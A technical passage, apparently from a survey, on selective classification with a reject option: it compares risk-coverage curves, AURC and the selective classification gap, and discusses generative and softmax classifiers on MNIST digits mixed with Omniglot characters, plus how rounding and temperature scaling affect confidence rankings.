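At full coverage the classifier answers every input, so the confidence score has no effect and the more accurate classifier has the lower risk. At a coverage of 0.1, a classifier answers only the tenth of inputs with the highest confidence scores, so it could misclassify most of the others without raising its risk at that coverage.

In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) noted that earlier studies comparing classifiers on gene-activity data had required them to classify every sample, however low the confidence. Such comparisons cover only the right-hand end of the curve. The next table extends the example to 1,000 inputs, with invented error counts for a stronger classifier S and a weaker classifier W.

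| Coverage | Bound for S (95%) | Bound for W (90%) | Risk of S | Risk of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 50/1000 = 0.050 | 100/1000 = 0.100 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.053 | 30/950 = 0.032 | 62/950 = 0.065 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 20/900 = 0.022 | 35/900 = 0.039 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 10/700 = 0.014 | 8/700 = 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 5/500 = 0.010 | 2/500 = 0.004 |

Classifier W makes twice as many errors as classifier S but has fewer errors among its most confident predictions, so their risk-coverage curves cross between coverages of 0.7 and 0.9. Below a coverage of 0.9, the lower bounds that accuracy places on risk are zero for both classifiers, so accuracy alone no longer favours either one.

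Higher accuracy guarantees lower risk only above a certain coverage. Let the accuracies be $a$ and $b$, with $a>b$, and suppose that rejection never raises the stronger classifier's risk above its full-coverage level of $1-a$. At coverage $c$, the weaker classifier's risk is at least $1-b/c$, so it can have the lower risk only where $1-b/c<1-a$, which means $c<b/a$. For S and W, $b/a$ is 0.947, so S's 5-point lead in accuracy guarantees it the lower risk over only about the last 5 percent of coverage. If W had an accuracy of 60 percent, the guarantee would extend down to a coverage of 0.63.

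If the less accurate classifier has the lower risk at any coverage, the two curves must cross, because it has the higher risk at full coverage. A lower AURC for the less accurate classifier implies that they cross, since its curve must then lie below the other one somewhere. The curves can also cross when the more accurate classifier has the lower AURC. AURC can favour the less accurate classifier because it gives more weight to errors made with high confidence. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC as an average of the errors, each with a weight of $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with a lower confidence score. An error at the edge of the top 1 percent has a weight of 4.6, one in the middle of the ranking 0.69, and one a tenth of the way up from the bottom 0.11. Extra accuracy on the least confident inputs therefore barely changes AURC, although it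 counts fully at full coverage.

Two classifiers that differ in accuracy need not have risk-coverage curves that cross. If both rank perfectly, the more accurate one's risk is never higher. The curves also cannot cross if the more accurate classifier is the best one possible and ranks inputs by their true conditional risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the classifier with the lowest error at full coverage is also an optimal choice at every target coverage, so only the reject rule has to change. Low risk at low coverage therefore does not require lower accuracy. When a less accurate classifier has lower risk at low coverage, the more accurate one has either poor answers or a poor ranking among the inputs it accepts. In Rabanser's experiments, by contrast, stronger privacy lowered the networks' accuracy and also moved their curves further from their own bounds.

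Unknown-class inputs make a crossing easier. Suppose they make up a fifth of the test set and S's score does not separate them from known-class inputs. At any coverage, about a fifth of S's answers are then wrong because the input belongs to an unknown class, so its risk never falls below about 0.20. If W ranks every unknown-class input last, its risk at a coverage of 0.8 is 0.10, even if it orders the known-class inputs at random. At full coverage, S still has the lower risk, 0.24 against 0.28. A generative classifier that is less accurate but has a useful density could have a curve like W's, and researchers have observed such a crossing on digits mixed with unfamiliar characters.

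### Why classifiers miss the bound

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define the selective classification gap as the vertical distance between a classifier's curve and its perfect-ordering bound. The area between the two curves over all coverages is the excess AURC. They give a five-term upper limit on the gap at each coverage.

The first term, Bayes noise, is the average probability that the best possible classifier would get an answered input wrong. The approximation term is meant to measure how much worse the trained classifier is than the best possible one on those inputs. The printed formula does not quite do this, because it compares the probability that the answer is right with the probability of class 1. It is therefore above zero even for the best possible classifier when that classifier correctly prefers class 0.

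The ranking term is the difference in accuracy between the inputs the classifier answers and the equally large set on which its answers are most likely to be right. It is narrower than the ranking error in the table of ten predictions, which measured the distance from an ordering based on the actual outcomes. A statistical term covers chance variation in a finite test set, and a final term covers imperfect training and any shift between training and test data.

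The two normal distributions $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$ show why the narrower definition matters. The best classifier for them has an accuracy of 0.841, so its bound is zero at a coverage of 0.48. Chow's rule gives a risk of 0.037 at that coverage, and no rule based on the input can do better. The ranking term is therefore zero, and the whole gap between the risk and the bound is Bayes noise. Reaching the bound requires knowing whether each answer is right, but even a perfect score gives only the probability that it is, so neither a generative nor a discriminative classifier can reach the bound on ambiguous inputs.

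The five terms work better as a list of causes than as an error budget, because they do not add up to the gap. At full coverage the gap is always zero, yet the Bayes noise in this example is 0.159. If the approximation term measures the extra probability of error, as intended, it and the Bayes noise add up to the selective risk. That is already at least as large as the gap, so the inequality would hold even without the ranking term. A line in Rabanser and Papernot's proof does split the gap exactly, into the ranking term and the distance from the bound that remains under the best input-based ordering.

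The statistical term also needs care at low coverage, because only $cn$ of the $n$ test inputs contribute to the selective risk at coverage $c$. Rabanser and Papernot make the term inversely proportional to the square root of $n$ instead of $cn$. With 10,000 test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on chance variation, gives a 95 percent margin of 0.014 at full coverage. At a coverage of 0.05, only 500 inputs are answered and the margin grows to 0.061, far larger than most differences between good classifiers. Choosing the threshold on separate data adds further error. With 1,000 validation inputs and a target coverage of 0.8, the actual coverage typically misses the target by about 0.013.

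### Experiments on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot varied the suspected causes one at a time. Their synthetic data was the two-moons set, in which two classes form interlocking crescents in the plane. They added noise at four levels, from 0.1 to 1.5, and the curve fell further below the bound as the classes overlapped more. The gap also grew when they replaced a small neural network with logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary between the crescents.

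For real images, they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, and compared the 10, 25 and 50 percent of images with the noisiest labels. Curves were again lower when the labels were noisier. To test model capacity, they trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and two larger networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. The larger networks had smaller gaps on both CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs.

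They then compared four confidence scores on CIFAR-100. The first two were the plain softmax response and the softmax response after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant to make the probabilities more accurate. The third came from self-adaptive training, which replaces doubtful training labels as training proceeds and adds an output for abstaining. The fourth came from a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. The table gives the area of the gap from Rabanser's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, with the expected calibration error in brackets. This error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of inputs with similar confidence.

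| Confidence score | Small CNN | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 reduced the area by 0.053, more than any change of score did. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. The ensemble had the smallest gap in every column, but ensembles and self-adaptive training can change the predictions as well as their ranking. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute an improvement to a single term.

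This matters for their smaller experiment with language models, which tested Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters on the multiple-choice question sets ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They concluded that greater capacity reduces the gap. Random ordering has an excess AURC of about $-a\ln a$, so dividing by this value adjusts for the difference in accuracy.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess relative to random ordering |
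|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 0.562 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 0.689 | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| 4B, MMLU | 0.596 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 12B, MMLU | 0.745 | 0.082 | 0.37 |

On this scale, the larger model ranks its answers no better than the smaller one. Its gap is smaller because it is more accurate. The 4B model's excess AURC on MMLU was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random ordering gives an excess AURC of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence predicted which answers were right at best slightly better than random.

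Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a network's confidence leaves out useful information by training a second, small network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the first one's confidence does, a better ranking should be possible. During training, this advantage stayed near zero on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it grew large for the softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for ensembles and self-adaptive training. A discriminative network can therefore already contain the information needed for a better ranking without modeling the inputs.

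In their last set of experiments, Rabanser and Papernot changed the test data. They sheared, rotated and translated the two-moons data, corrupted CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and simulated weather, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The gap widened as the shift grew. Rabanser and Papernot used only inputs from known classes in these tests, and they leave to future work the case where a classifier must reject an input as unknown.

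### Why recalibration rarely moves the curve

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so recalibrating them with a strictly increasing function, which preserves that order, cannot change the curve. A function with a flat stretch can change it by creating ties, as histogram binning does when it replaces all scores in a range with a single value. If binning gives the same score to the inputs at ranks 6, 7 and 8 in the table of ten predictions, a classifier that answers seven inputs must pick two of these three at random, and its expected risk rises from 0.14 to 0.24. Rabanser's thesis listed a form of binning among the ways to improve ranking, along with vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately. The later paper advises against histogram binning and vector scaling, citing tests in which both made the ranking worse.

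Temperature scaling is a less simple case, because it acts on the logits and not directly on the confidence score. With temperature $T$, the softmax response becomes

$$s_T(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where $d_j$ is the amount by which the largest logit exceeds the logit of each other class $j$. With two classes there is only one such difference. A larger difference then means a higher score at every temperature, so the order never changes, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) also notes for language models choosing between two options. *Safety-Flag* (2026) relies on this property in its tests of language models that flag harmful content. Abstaining on low-confidence items cut the risk of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.136 to 0.044, and temperature scaling could not alter the result.

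With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order of inputs by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs, one with logits of $-2$, $-3$ and $-3$ and the other with logits of 0, $-0.1$ and $-3$. Their scores are 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.7. A low temperature gives most weight to the gap between the top two logits, which is only 0.1 for the second input. A high temperature gives more weight to the sum of the gaps between the top logit and all the others, which is 2 for the first input and 3.1 for the second.

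Temperature scaling reverses the order of every pair of inputs that has a single switching point between 1 and the chosen temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect a vanishingly small share of inputs because each pair changes order only at isolated temperatures, but this understates how often swaps can happen. Their measurements are better evidence that the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling changed the gap area by no more than 0.001 for any of the three networks, although they also cite other studies that found modest improvements.

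Temperature scaling affects a generative classifier's posterior as it does any softmax, because Bayes' rule is a softmax over $\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)$. With two classes, it cannot change how inputs are ranked by confidence. With more classes, it can change the ranking, but the scaled posterior still depends only on the differences between these values. Adding a constant to all of an input's log-likelihoods leaves those differences unchanged, so temperature scaling cannot restore the information about unfamiliar inputs that the posterior leaves out.

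## The direct comparison: digits mixed with unfamiliar characters

In *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), Wang, Wang, Tamar and colleagues plotted generative classifiers and a softmax network on the same risk-coverage axes. The known classes were the ten digits of MNIST, which has 60,000 small images of handwriting for training and 10,000 for testing. To the test digits they added characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 alphabets, as unknown-class inputs.

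### Classifying by the nearest generated image

The method begins with a separate generative model for each digit, so one generator produces only 4s and another only 9s. A generator $G_c$ turns a latent vector $z$, a short list of numbers, into an image of class $c$. Wang and colleagues built one classifier from convolutional GANs with 15 latent dimensions and another from VAEs with 10, choosing both sizes by cross-validation.

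Given a test image $x$, the classifier looks for the latent vector in each generator whose image is nearest to $x$ in $L^2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. It then picks the class with the nearest image:

$$d_c(x)=\min_z \lVert G_c(z)-x\rVert_2,\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\min_c d_c(x),\qquad s(x)=-\min_c d_c(x)$$

The confidence score $s(x)$ comes from the same search. The closer the best match, the higher the score, so an image that no generator can reproduce closely gets a low score.

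A GAN has no encoder to suggest a latent vector, so the search starts by sampling vectors at random. The best one becomes the starting point for L-BFGS, an optimiser that follows the gradient and uses its recent steps to estimate the curvature. Sampling first helps because an optimiser that starts in a bad place can get stuck far from the best match. Each test image needs ten such searches, one per digit.

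For the VAE, Wang and colleagues replaced the search with a single pass through the encoder and decoder, then measured the distance between the test image and its reconstruction. This is much faster, but the decoder may be able to produce a closer image, so the distance is only an upper bound on $d_c(x)$.

The VAE classifier was 98.35 percent accurate on the ordinary MNIST test set, and the GAN classifier was 97.81 percent accurate. Nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the closest training image, was 96.91 percent accurate. All three use pixel distance, so the generators' advantage over nearest neighbour comes from producing images missing from the training set. Wang and colleagues show several digits that nearest neighbour got wrong and the VAE got right because it generated a close match of the correct class. The CNN was more accurate than either generative classifier.

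### What the nearest distance leaves out

The generative classifiers made two kinds of mistake. In one example, neither the GAN nor the VAE could reproduce an unusual 6, and each assigned it to a different wrong class. Their confidence scores for these answers were in the lowest 5.5 and 7.1 percent, respectively, so rejecting a modest share of inputs would have removed the error. In the other example, the test image was a 5, but the GAN's generator of 8s and the VAE's generator of 6s could both produce something similar. A good match from the wrong generator results in a high score, so rejection by distance may fail.

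The score has this weakness because it ignores the distance to the second-best class. The invented example below has two classes, with distances in thousandths. The fourth column shows the posterior obtained by applying a softmax to the negative distances.

| Image | Distance to nearest 4 | Distance to nearest 9 | Largest posterior | Largest posterior with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 3 | 9 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
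| Scrawl between 4 and 9 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Omniglot character | 30 | 42 | 0.99999 | 0.5 |

The nearest distance correctly ranks the Omniglot character last, but it ranks the scrawl just behind the clear 4. The posterior ranks the scrawl last and the Omniglot character first. Wang and colleagues' score therefore measures novelty. It fails to flag ambiguous inputs, as a density does, although it is not a density.

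The last column uses a remedy from the closest relative of this method. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also trained one VAE per digit and searched its latent space, starting from the best of 8,000 random points. They compared classes by a lower bound on the likelihood instead of a distance. They found that the resulting posterior could be very confident about images far from any digit, so they added a constant $\eta$ to every class's term before dividing by the total:

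$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)}+\eta\right)}$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the likelihood bound for class $y$, and $\alpha$ is a scale fitted on labelled data. If every likelihood is tiny, the offset $\eta$ dominates and the classes get nearly equal posteriors. The table uses $\eta = 10^{-6}$, which barely affects the first two images but lowers the largest posterior of the third to 0.5.

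Schott and colleagues set $\eta$ so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 0.9. For a digit that fits only one of the ten classes, this makes $\eta$ about an eightieth of that class's term. If the term fell by a factor of 80, the confidence would drop to 0.18. With this offset, confidence can fall for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. The same offset did not help an ordinary CNN with unrecognisable images.

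### Where the CNN's risk stops falling

Wang and colleagues added 31,460 Omniglot characters to the 10,000 MNIST test digits, so 76 percent of the 41,460 images belong to no known class. Even a perfect digit classifier would have a risk of 0.759 at full coverage, so a useful system has to reject most of the images.

The CNN's confidence score was the softmax response. At the strictest threshold, which accepts only images with a score of exactly 1, the CNN still accepted 5,644 images, including 343 Omniglot characters. Even if it classified every accepted digit correctly, its risk was 343/5,644, or 6.1 percent. No threshold could lower this figure, because no image scored higher than 1. Assuming all 10,000 test digits were in the mixture, the coverage at this point was about 13.6 percent.

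By the same counts, the CNN separated the two kinds of image fairly well. It gave the maximum score to 5,301 digits (53 percent) but to only 1.1 percent of the Omniglot characters. The risk at that score is as high as 6.1 percent because the test set had three times as many characters as digits. At the same acceptance rates, the risk would be 2.0 percent with equal numbers of each, and 0.2 percent with one character for every nine digits.

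### How the curves cross

Both generative classifiers had lower risk than the CNN at low coverage, and their risk fell to zero as the threshold became stricter. At high coverage, the CNN, which was more accurate on digits, had lower risk, so the curves crossed.

One example suggests how the generators achieved this. The CNN gave an Omniglot character the highest possible confidence, but the distance to the nearest image the GAN could produce was on the order of $10^{-2}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for the digits in Wang and colleagues' illustrations. The GAN can only generate digits, so it could not match the character's strokes.

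A classifier with a measured risk of zero could still make errors at that threshold. If it accepts 1,000 images and gets them all right, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is far below 6.1 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap at low coverage unless the classifier accepted very few images.

At full coverage, the CNN's advantage is small in absolute terms. The VAE classifier labels 9,835 of the 41,460 images correctly, for a risk of 0.763, and the GAN classifier has a risk of 0.764. A CNN with the 99.1 percent accuracy on the digits that Schott and colleagues reported for theirs would have a risk of 0.761. If each classifier accepted all the digits and nothing else, coverage would be 24 percent and the gap would be wider, with risks of 0.017 for the VAE and 0.009 for the CNN.

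With this mixture, the comparison mainly tests novelty detection. At full coverage the VAE makes 31,625 errors, all but 165 of them on Omniglot characters. A score that ranked every character below every digit would do very well even if it ordered the digits at random. The curves are therefore little help in judging how the two kinds of classifier handle ambiguous digits, where the nearest distance ought to be weakest.

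### A generator as gatekeeper for the CNN

Wang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of model. They compared the generator's nearest distance with a threshold to accept or reject each image, then used the CNN to classify only the accepted images. They did not use the generator's own choice of class.

| System | Source of the class | Confidence score | Lowest coverages | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
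| CNN | CNN | softmax response | risk stays at 6.1 percent | lower risk than either generative classifier |
| Generative classifier | nearest generated image | nearest distance | risk falls to zero | higher risk than the CNN |
| Gated system | CNN | nearest distance | risk at or below the CNN's | same risk as the CNN |

According to the paper's text, the gated system's curve is "at or below the CNN curve" throughout. The figure's caption has the stronger claim that the gated system outperforms the CNN "for all coverage values". This cannot be true at full coverage, where both systems give the CNN's answer to every image, so the text's wording is the accurate one.

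The gated system and the plain CNN differ only in their confidence score, so any difference between their curves comes from that score. This makes comparing them cleaner than comparing the CNN with a generative classifier. On this mixture, the nearest distance was at least as good a score as the softmax response at every coverage, and better at some.

That result might not hold for digits alone. The gated system ignores the softmax response, which is a good guide to a network's mistakes on familiar digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a correctly classified digit had a higher softmax response than a misclassified one in 97 percent of pairs. If unknown characters were rare, the loss of this information could outweigh the gain from better novelty detection. Later systems use both scores.

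### How much of the result is rounding

Softmax outputs are all positive, so the CNN's scores of exactly 1 must come from rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the usual format, the largest probability becomes exactly 1 when the others add up to less than about $6\times10^{-8}$. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, this happens once the top logit leads by about 16.6. Images with leads of 20 and 30 both get a score of 1, although their exact scores are about $1-2\times10^{-9}$ and $1-9\times10^{-14}$. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves in general that once the output has rounded to 1, raising the top logit further doesn't change it.

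Computing the softmax with more precision would put the 5,644 tied images in order without changing which images are in the group. The CNN's risk at a coverage of 13.6 percent would still be 6.1 percent, so that figure reflects a real failure of its ranking. Only the curve to the left of that point would change. If the 343 characters all had the smallest leads in the group, the CNN's risk would be zero up to a coverage of 12.8 percent. If they had the largest leads, the risk would rise as coverage fell.

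The flat end of the CNN's curve is therefore partly caused by the number format. Wang and colleagues contrast this flat end with the vanishing risk of the generative classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot bound the loss from tied scores by the share of the test set in the largest tied group. Here that share is 0.136, more than twice the CNN's risk, so their bound does not rule out a zero-risk region hidden by the ties.

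Jaeger and colleagues noticed the same problem by accident when they stored logits at 16-bit precision to save disk space and the rankings got worse. They then measured the effect at several precisions. The table gives some of their results for test images from known classes, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. The vision transformers, a newer type of network, had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

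| Network and test data | Rounding errors at 32 bits | AURC at 32 bits | AURC at 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| CNN, house numbers | 17.3% | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| Vision transformer, grouped ImageNet classes | 52.6% | 4.56 | 1.89 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 3.48 | 0.95 |

Jaeger and colleagues call the effect marginal for their CNNs, but far fewer of those networks' scores rounded to 1. In Wang and colleagues' test, 53 percent of the digits had tied scores, close to the rate in the third row, where extra precision cut the AURC by more than half. None of these four test sets contained unknown classes, so the results do not show where the 343 characters would fall in a finer ranking.

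Scores taken directly from the logits could change more than the order within the tied group. The largest logit ranks images differently from the softmax response, so it could also change which images are accepted at 13.6 percent coverage. When Jaeger and colleagues mixed house numbers with CIFAR-10 objects, using the largest logit instead of a 64-bit softmax response lowered a CNN's AURC from 0.055 to 0.052. On house numbers alone, it raised the AURC from 0.0049 to 0.0055. A fair rerun of the digit experiment would include both scores.

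### Other softmax networks on the same pair

Several studies have tested how well the confidence scores of softmax networks distinguish MNIST digits from Omniglot characters. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen digit gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen character. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

The softmax response did well in all of them, but to different degrees. Hendrycks and Gimpel's small fully connected network had an AUROC of 96 percent, although its average confidence on Omniglot characters was 86 percent. Malinin and Gales reported 98.8 percent in 2018, according to a table in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021). *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) reported 100.0 percent for a CNN. At a threshold that accepted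 95 percent of the digits, the CNN accepted 0.0 percent of the characters.

At those last rates, the network would accept 9,500 digits and at most about 15 of the 31,460 characters in Wang and colleagues' mixture, for a coverage of 23 percent. It classified 99.0 percent of digits correctly, so its risk would be about 1.2 percent even if it accepted every digit it misclassified. Wang and colleagues' CNN had a risk of 6.1 percent at a lower coverage. That figure comes from one trained network and one set of prepared images, and does not set a limit on how well softmax networks can do on this pair of datasets.

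How the images were prepared may explain part of the difference. Vernekar and colleagues describe shrinking the characters to 28 by 28 pixels, the size of MNIST images. After that step, stroke thickness, position and contrast could all make the characters easier or harder to tell from digits.

Wang and colleagues also filtered the Omniglot images by hand. Some alphabets contain a plain circle or a single vertical stroke, which no classifier could tell from a 0 or a 1. Removing such characters is reasonable for testing clearly unfamiliar inputs, but it also removes errors that neither kind of classifier could avoid, which makes a risk of zero easier to reach. Unfiltered handwriting can be much harder. In Vernekar and colleagues' tests, replacing Omniglot with handwritten English letters lowered the softmax network's AUROC from 100.0 to 93.6 percent and raised the share of unknown images it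 accepted from 0.0 to 28 percent.

### Distance, likelihood and the choice of datasets

The generative classifiers succeeded on this pair using the nearest distance, but a generative model's density might not work as well. The nearest distance measures only how closely a generator can match an image, while a likelihood also depends on how often the generator produces such an image. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021), a VAE trained on small pictures of clothing had an AUROC of only 27 percent when its likelihood bound was used to separate clothing from MNIST digits, so it usually rated the unfamiliar digits as more likely. Both datasets are about as simple as those in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

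Distance can fail too, depending on which dataset supplies the known classes. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) used a VAE's reconstruction error, which is close to the score in Wang and colleagues' VAE classifier. A VAE trained on MNIST had clearly different errors on digits and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The same network trained on KMNIST had overlapping errors on the two sets, possibly because a model that can reconstruct complicated characters can also reconstruct digits, which are simpler. Wang and colleagues trained on digits and tested on characters, which may be the easier direction.

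Colour photographs make this difficulty worse. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) shows that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructs images from several other datasets very well. If a generator can reproduce almost any image, the nearest distance is small for almost every image, and the score is little help in telling whether an image belongs to a known class. Wang and colleagues note that replacing pixel distance in their method with a similarity measure learned by a neural network might help with complex images, but the search could then find images that score as similar without looking similar.

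The space in which the distance is measured also matters. Vernekar and colleagues tested a method that fits a normal distribution to each class in a softmax network's internal features and scores an image by its distance from the nearest class centre. On MNIST and Omniglot its AUROC was 19.8 percent, so the unfamiliar characters were usually closer to a class centre than the digits were. When they trained on only the digits 0 to 4, the same method had an AUROC of 100.0 percent on Omniglot. Because results can differ this much between similar tests, success on one pair of datasets is weak evidence of success on another.

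Nearest neighbour would have been a useful control. It also produces a distance for each image, measured to the closest training digit, which could serve as a confidence score. Wang and colleagues plotted curves for the GAN, the VAE and the CNN but not for nearest neighbour, so their experiment does not show whether low risk at low coverage needs a generative model or only a record of what the training digits look like.

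### Replications and larger images

There appears to be no published replication of the risk-coverage comparison. Schott and colleagues' model is the closest in design, and it was almost as accurate on MNIST as their CNN, at 99.0 percent against 99.1 percent. They also adjusted the pixels of random noise images to raise the probability of a chosen digit above 90 percent. The CNN assigned probabilities that high to unrecognisable images, but the generative model did not. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the curves crossed, but the experiment measured neither coverage nor selective risk.

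Vernekar and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues among the generative approaches to detection, but compare their own method only with detectors built on classifiers. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares the accuracy of generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets with shifted test data.

*Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (2020) noted that fully generative classifiers had reached satisfactory accuracy only on MNIST. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues' classifier had 54 percent accuracy, while the CNN in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark had 94 percent. If rejection never raised the CNN's risk, this difference in accuracy would guarantee the CNN a lower risk at any coverage above 57 percent. On MNIST, where the VAE classifier was nearly as accurate as a 99.1 percent CNN,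 the same guarantee would hold only above 99 percent coverage.

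## Experiments that trade accuracy against image modelling

Early generative classifiers were much less accurate on photographs than softmax networks, partly because of their training objective. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) argued that maximum likelihood, the standard objective for generative models, gives almost no weight to the class label. When they gave the label more weight, accuracy rose but the models modelled the images less well.

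### What a label is worth

Maximum-likelihood training lowers the average negative log-likelihood of the training images and their labels. For one image $x$ with label $y$, this loss splits into two terms:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term measures how well the model describes the image, and the second how well it predicts the label. A model that ignores the class gives each of the $C$ classes a posterior of $1/C$, so its second term is $\log C$. With ten classes, that is 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

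The first term is far larger. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, where lower is better. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a plain flow in Fetaya and colleagues' experiments needed 3.47 bits for each, or about 7,400 nats for the whole image. Ignoring the label would add only 0.001 bits per dimension, too little to show in results with two decimal places.

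Fetaya and colleagues also explain this in terms of compression. A better likelihood model can encode an image in fewer bits, and knowing which of ten classes the image belongs to saves at most 3.3 bits out of more than 10,000. This may explain why earlier researchers found that giving a generative model the labels barely improved its likelihood, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

A model that predicts the class can even have a higher loss than one that ignores it, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Suppose that a model gives the right class a probability of almost 1 for 90 percent of images and $10^{-30}$ for the rest. Its average label loss is 6.9 nats, three times the loss from ignoring the label. Fetaya and colleagues tried to reduce this penalty by using distributions less sensitive to outliers and by smoothing the labels. Neither helped much, so the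 penalty is probably not the main cause of the low accuracy.

### Giving the label more weight

Fetaya and colleagues used a version of Glow, a normalizing flow, for their main experiments. The flow maps each image to a point in a latent space where each class has its own Gaussian distribution, and Bayes' rule then gives the class posterior. They compared plain maximum likelihood training with two alternatives.

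The first alternative, reweighting, divides the image term by the number of dimensions $D$ and adds a separate classification term:

$$-\frac{1}{D}\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

On CIFAR-10, this gives the label about 3,000 times the weight it has under plain maximum likelihood. The second alternative, the split prior, also gives the label extra weight, but it reserves a few latent dimensions for the class and treats them like the logits of an ordinary classifier. The remaining dimensions can then describe the rest of the image without separating the classes.

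| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the split prior raised accuracy from 57 to 84 percent but worsened the log-likelihood by 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 128 nats per image. That is more than 50 times what a model loses by ignoring the label, so maximum likelihood favours the less accurate model.

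PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same trade-off. With plain training it reached 3.05 bits per dimension but only 25.5 percent accuracy. Giving the classification term a weight of 1,000 raised accuracy to 85.8 percent but worsened the image term to 3.34. The plain PixelCNN++ seems to have been the best image model in the study, but it was the worst classifier. The comparison with the flows is not exact, because the flows also had to model extra channels of random noise.

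If rejection never raised the risk of the 94 percent accurate CNN in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, the CNN would be certain to have lower risk than the plain flow at any coverage above 60 percent, but certain to have lower risk than the split-prior flow only above 89 percent. Fetaya and colleagues did not plot the risk-coverage curves needed to compare the models at lower coverage.

### Why density says little about a wrong answer

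One might expect an image to have a much lower likelihood under the wrong class than under the right one. To see how large the difference needs to be, Fetaya and colleagues considered a classifier that gives the correct class a posterior of at least $1-\delta$. It is enough for that class's log-likelihood to exceed every other class's by

$$\log C+\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

For ten classes and $\delta=10^{-5}$, Fetaya and colleagues give this gap as "about 6" in base-10 logarithms, or 13.8 nats. This is tiny compared with the 7,400 nats of a CIFAR-10 image, and much smaller than the variation in likelihood from one image to the next. They plotted the likelihoods of test images under the correct class and under the most likely wrong class, and concluded that an image paired with the wrong label is not an outlier, even when the classifier is confident of the right one.

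This also limits density as a confidence score. If the classes are equally common and $\hat y$ is the classifier's answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(x)=\log p(x\mid\hat y)-\log C-\log p(\hat y\mid x)$$

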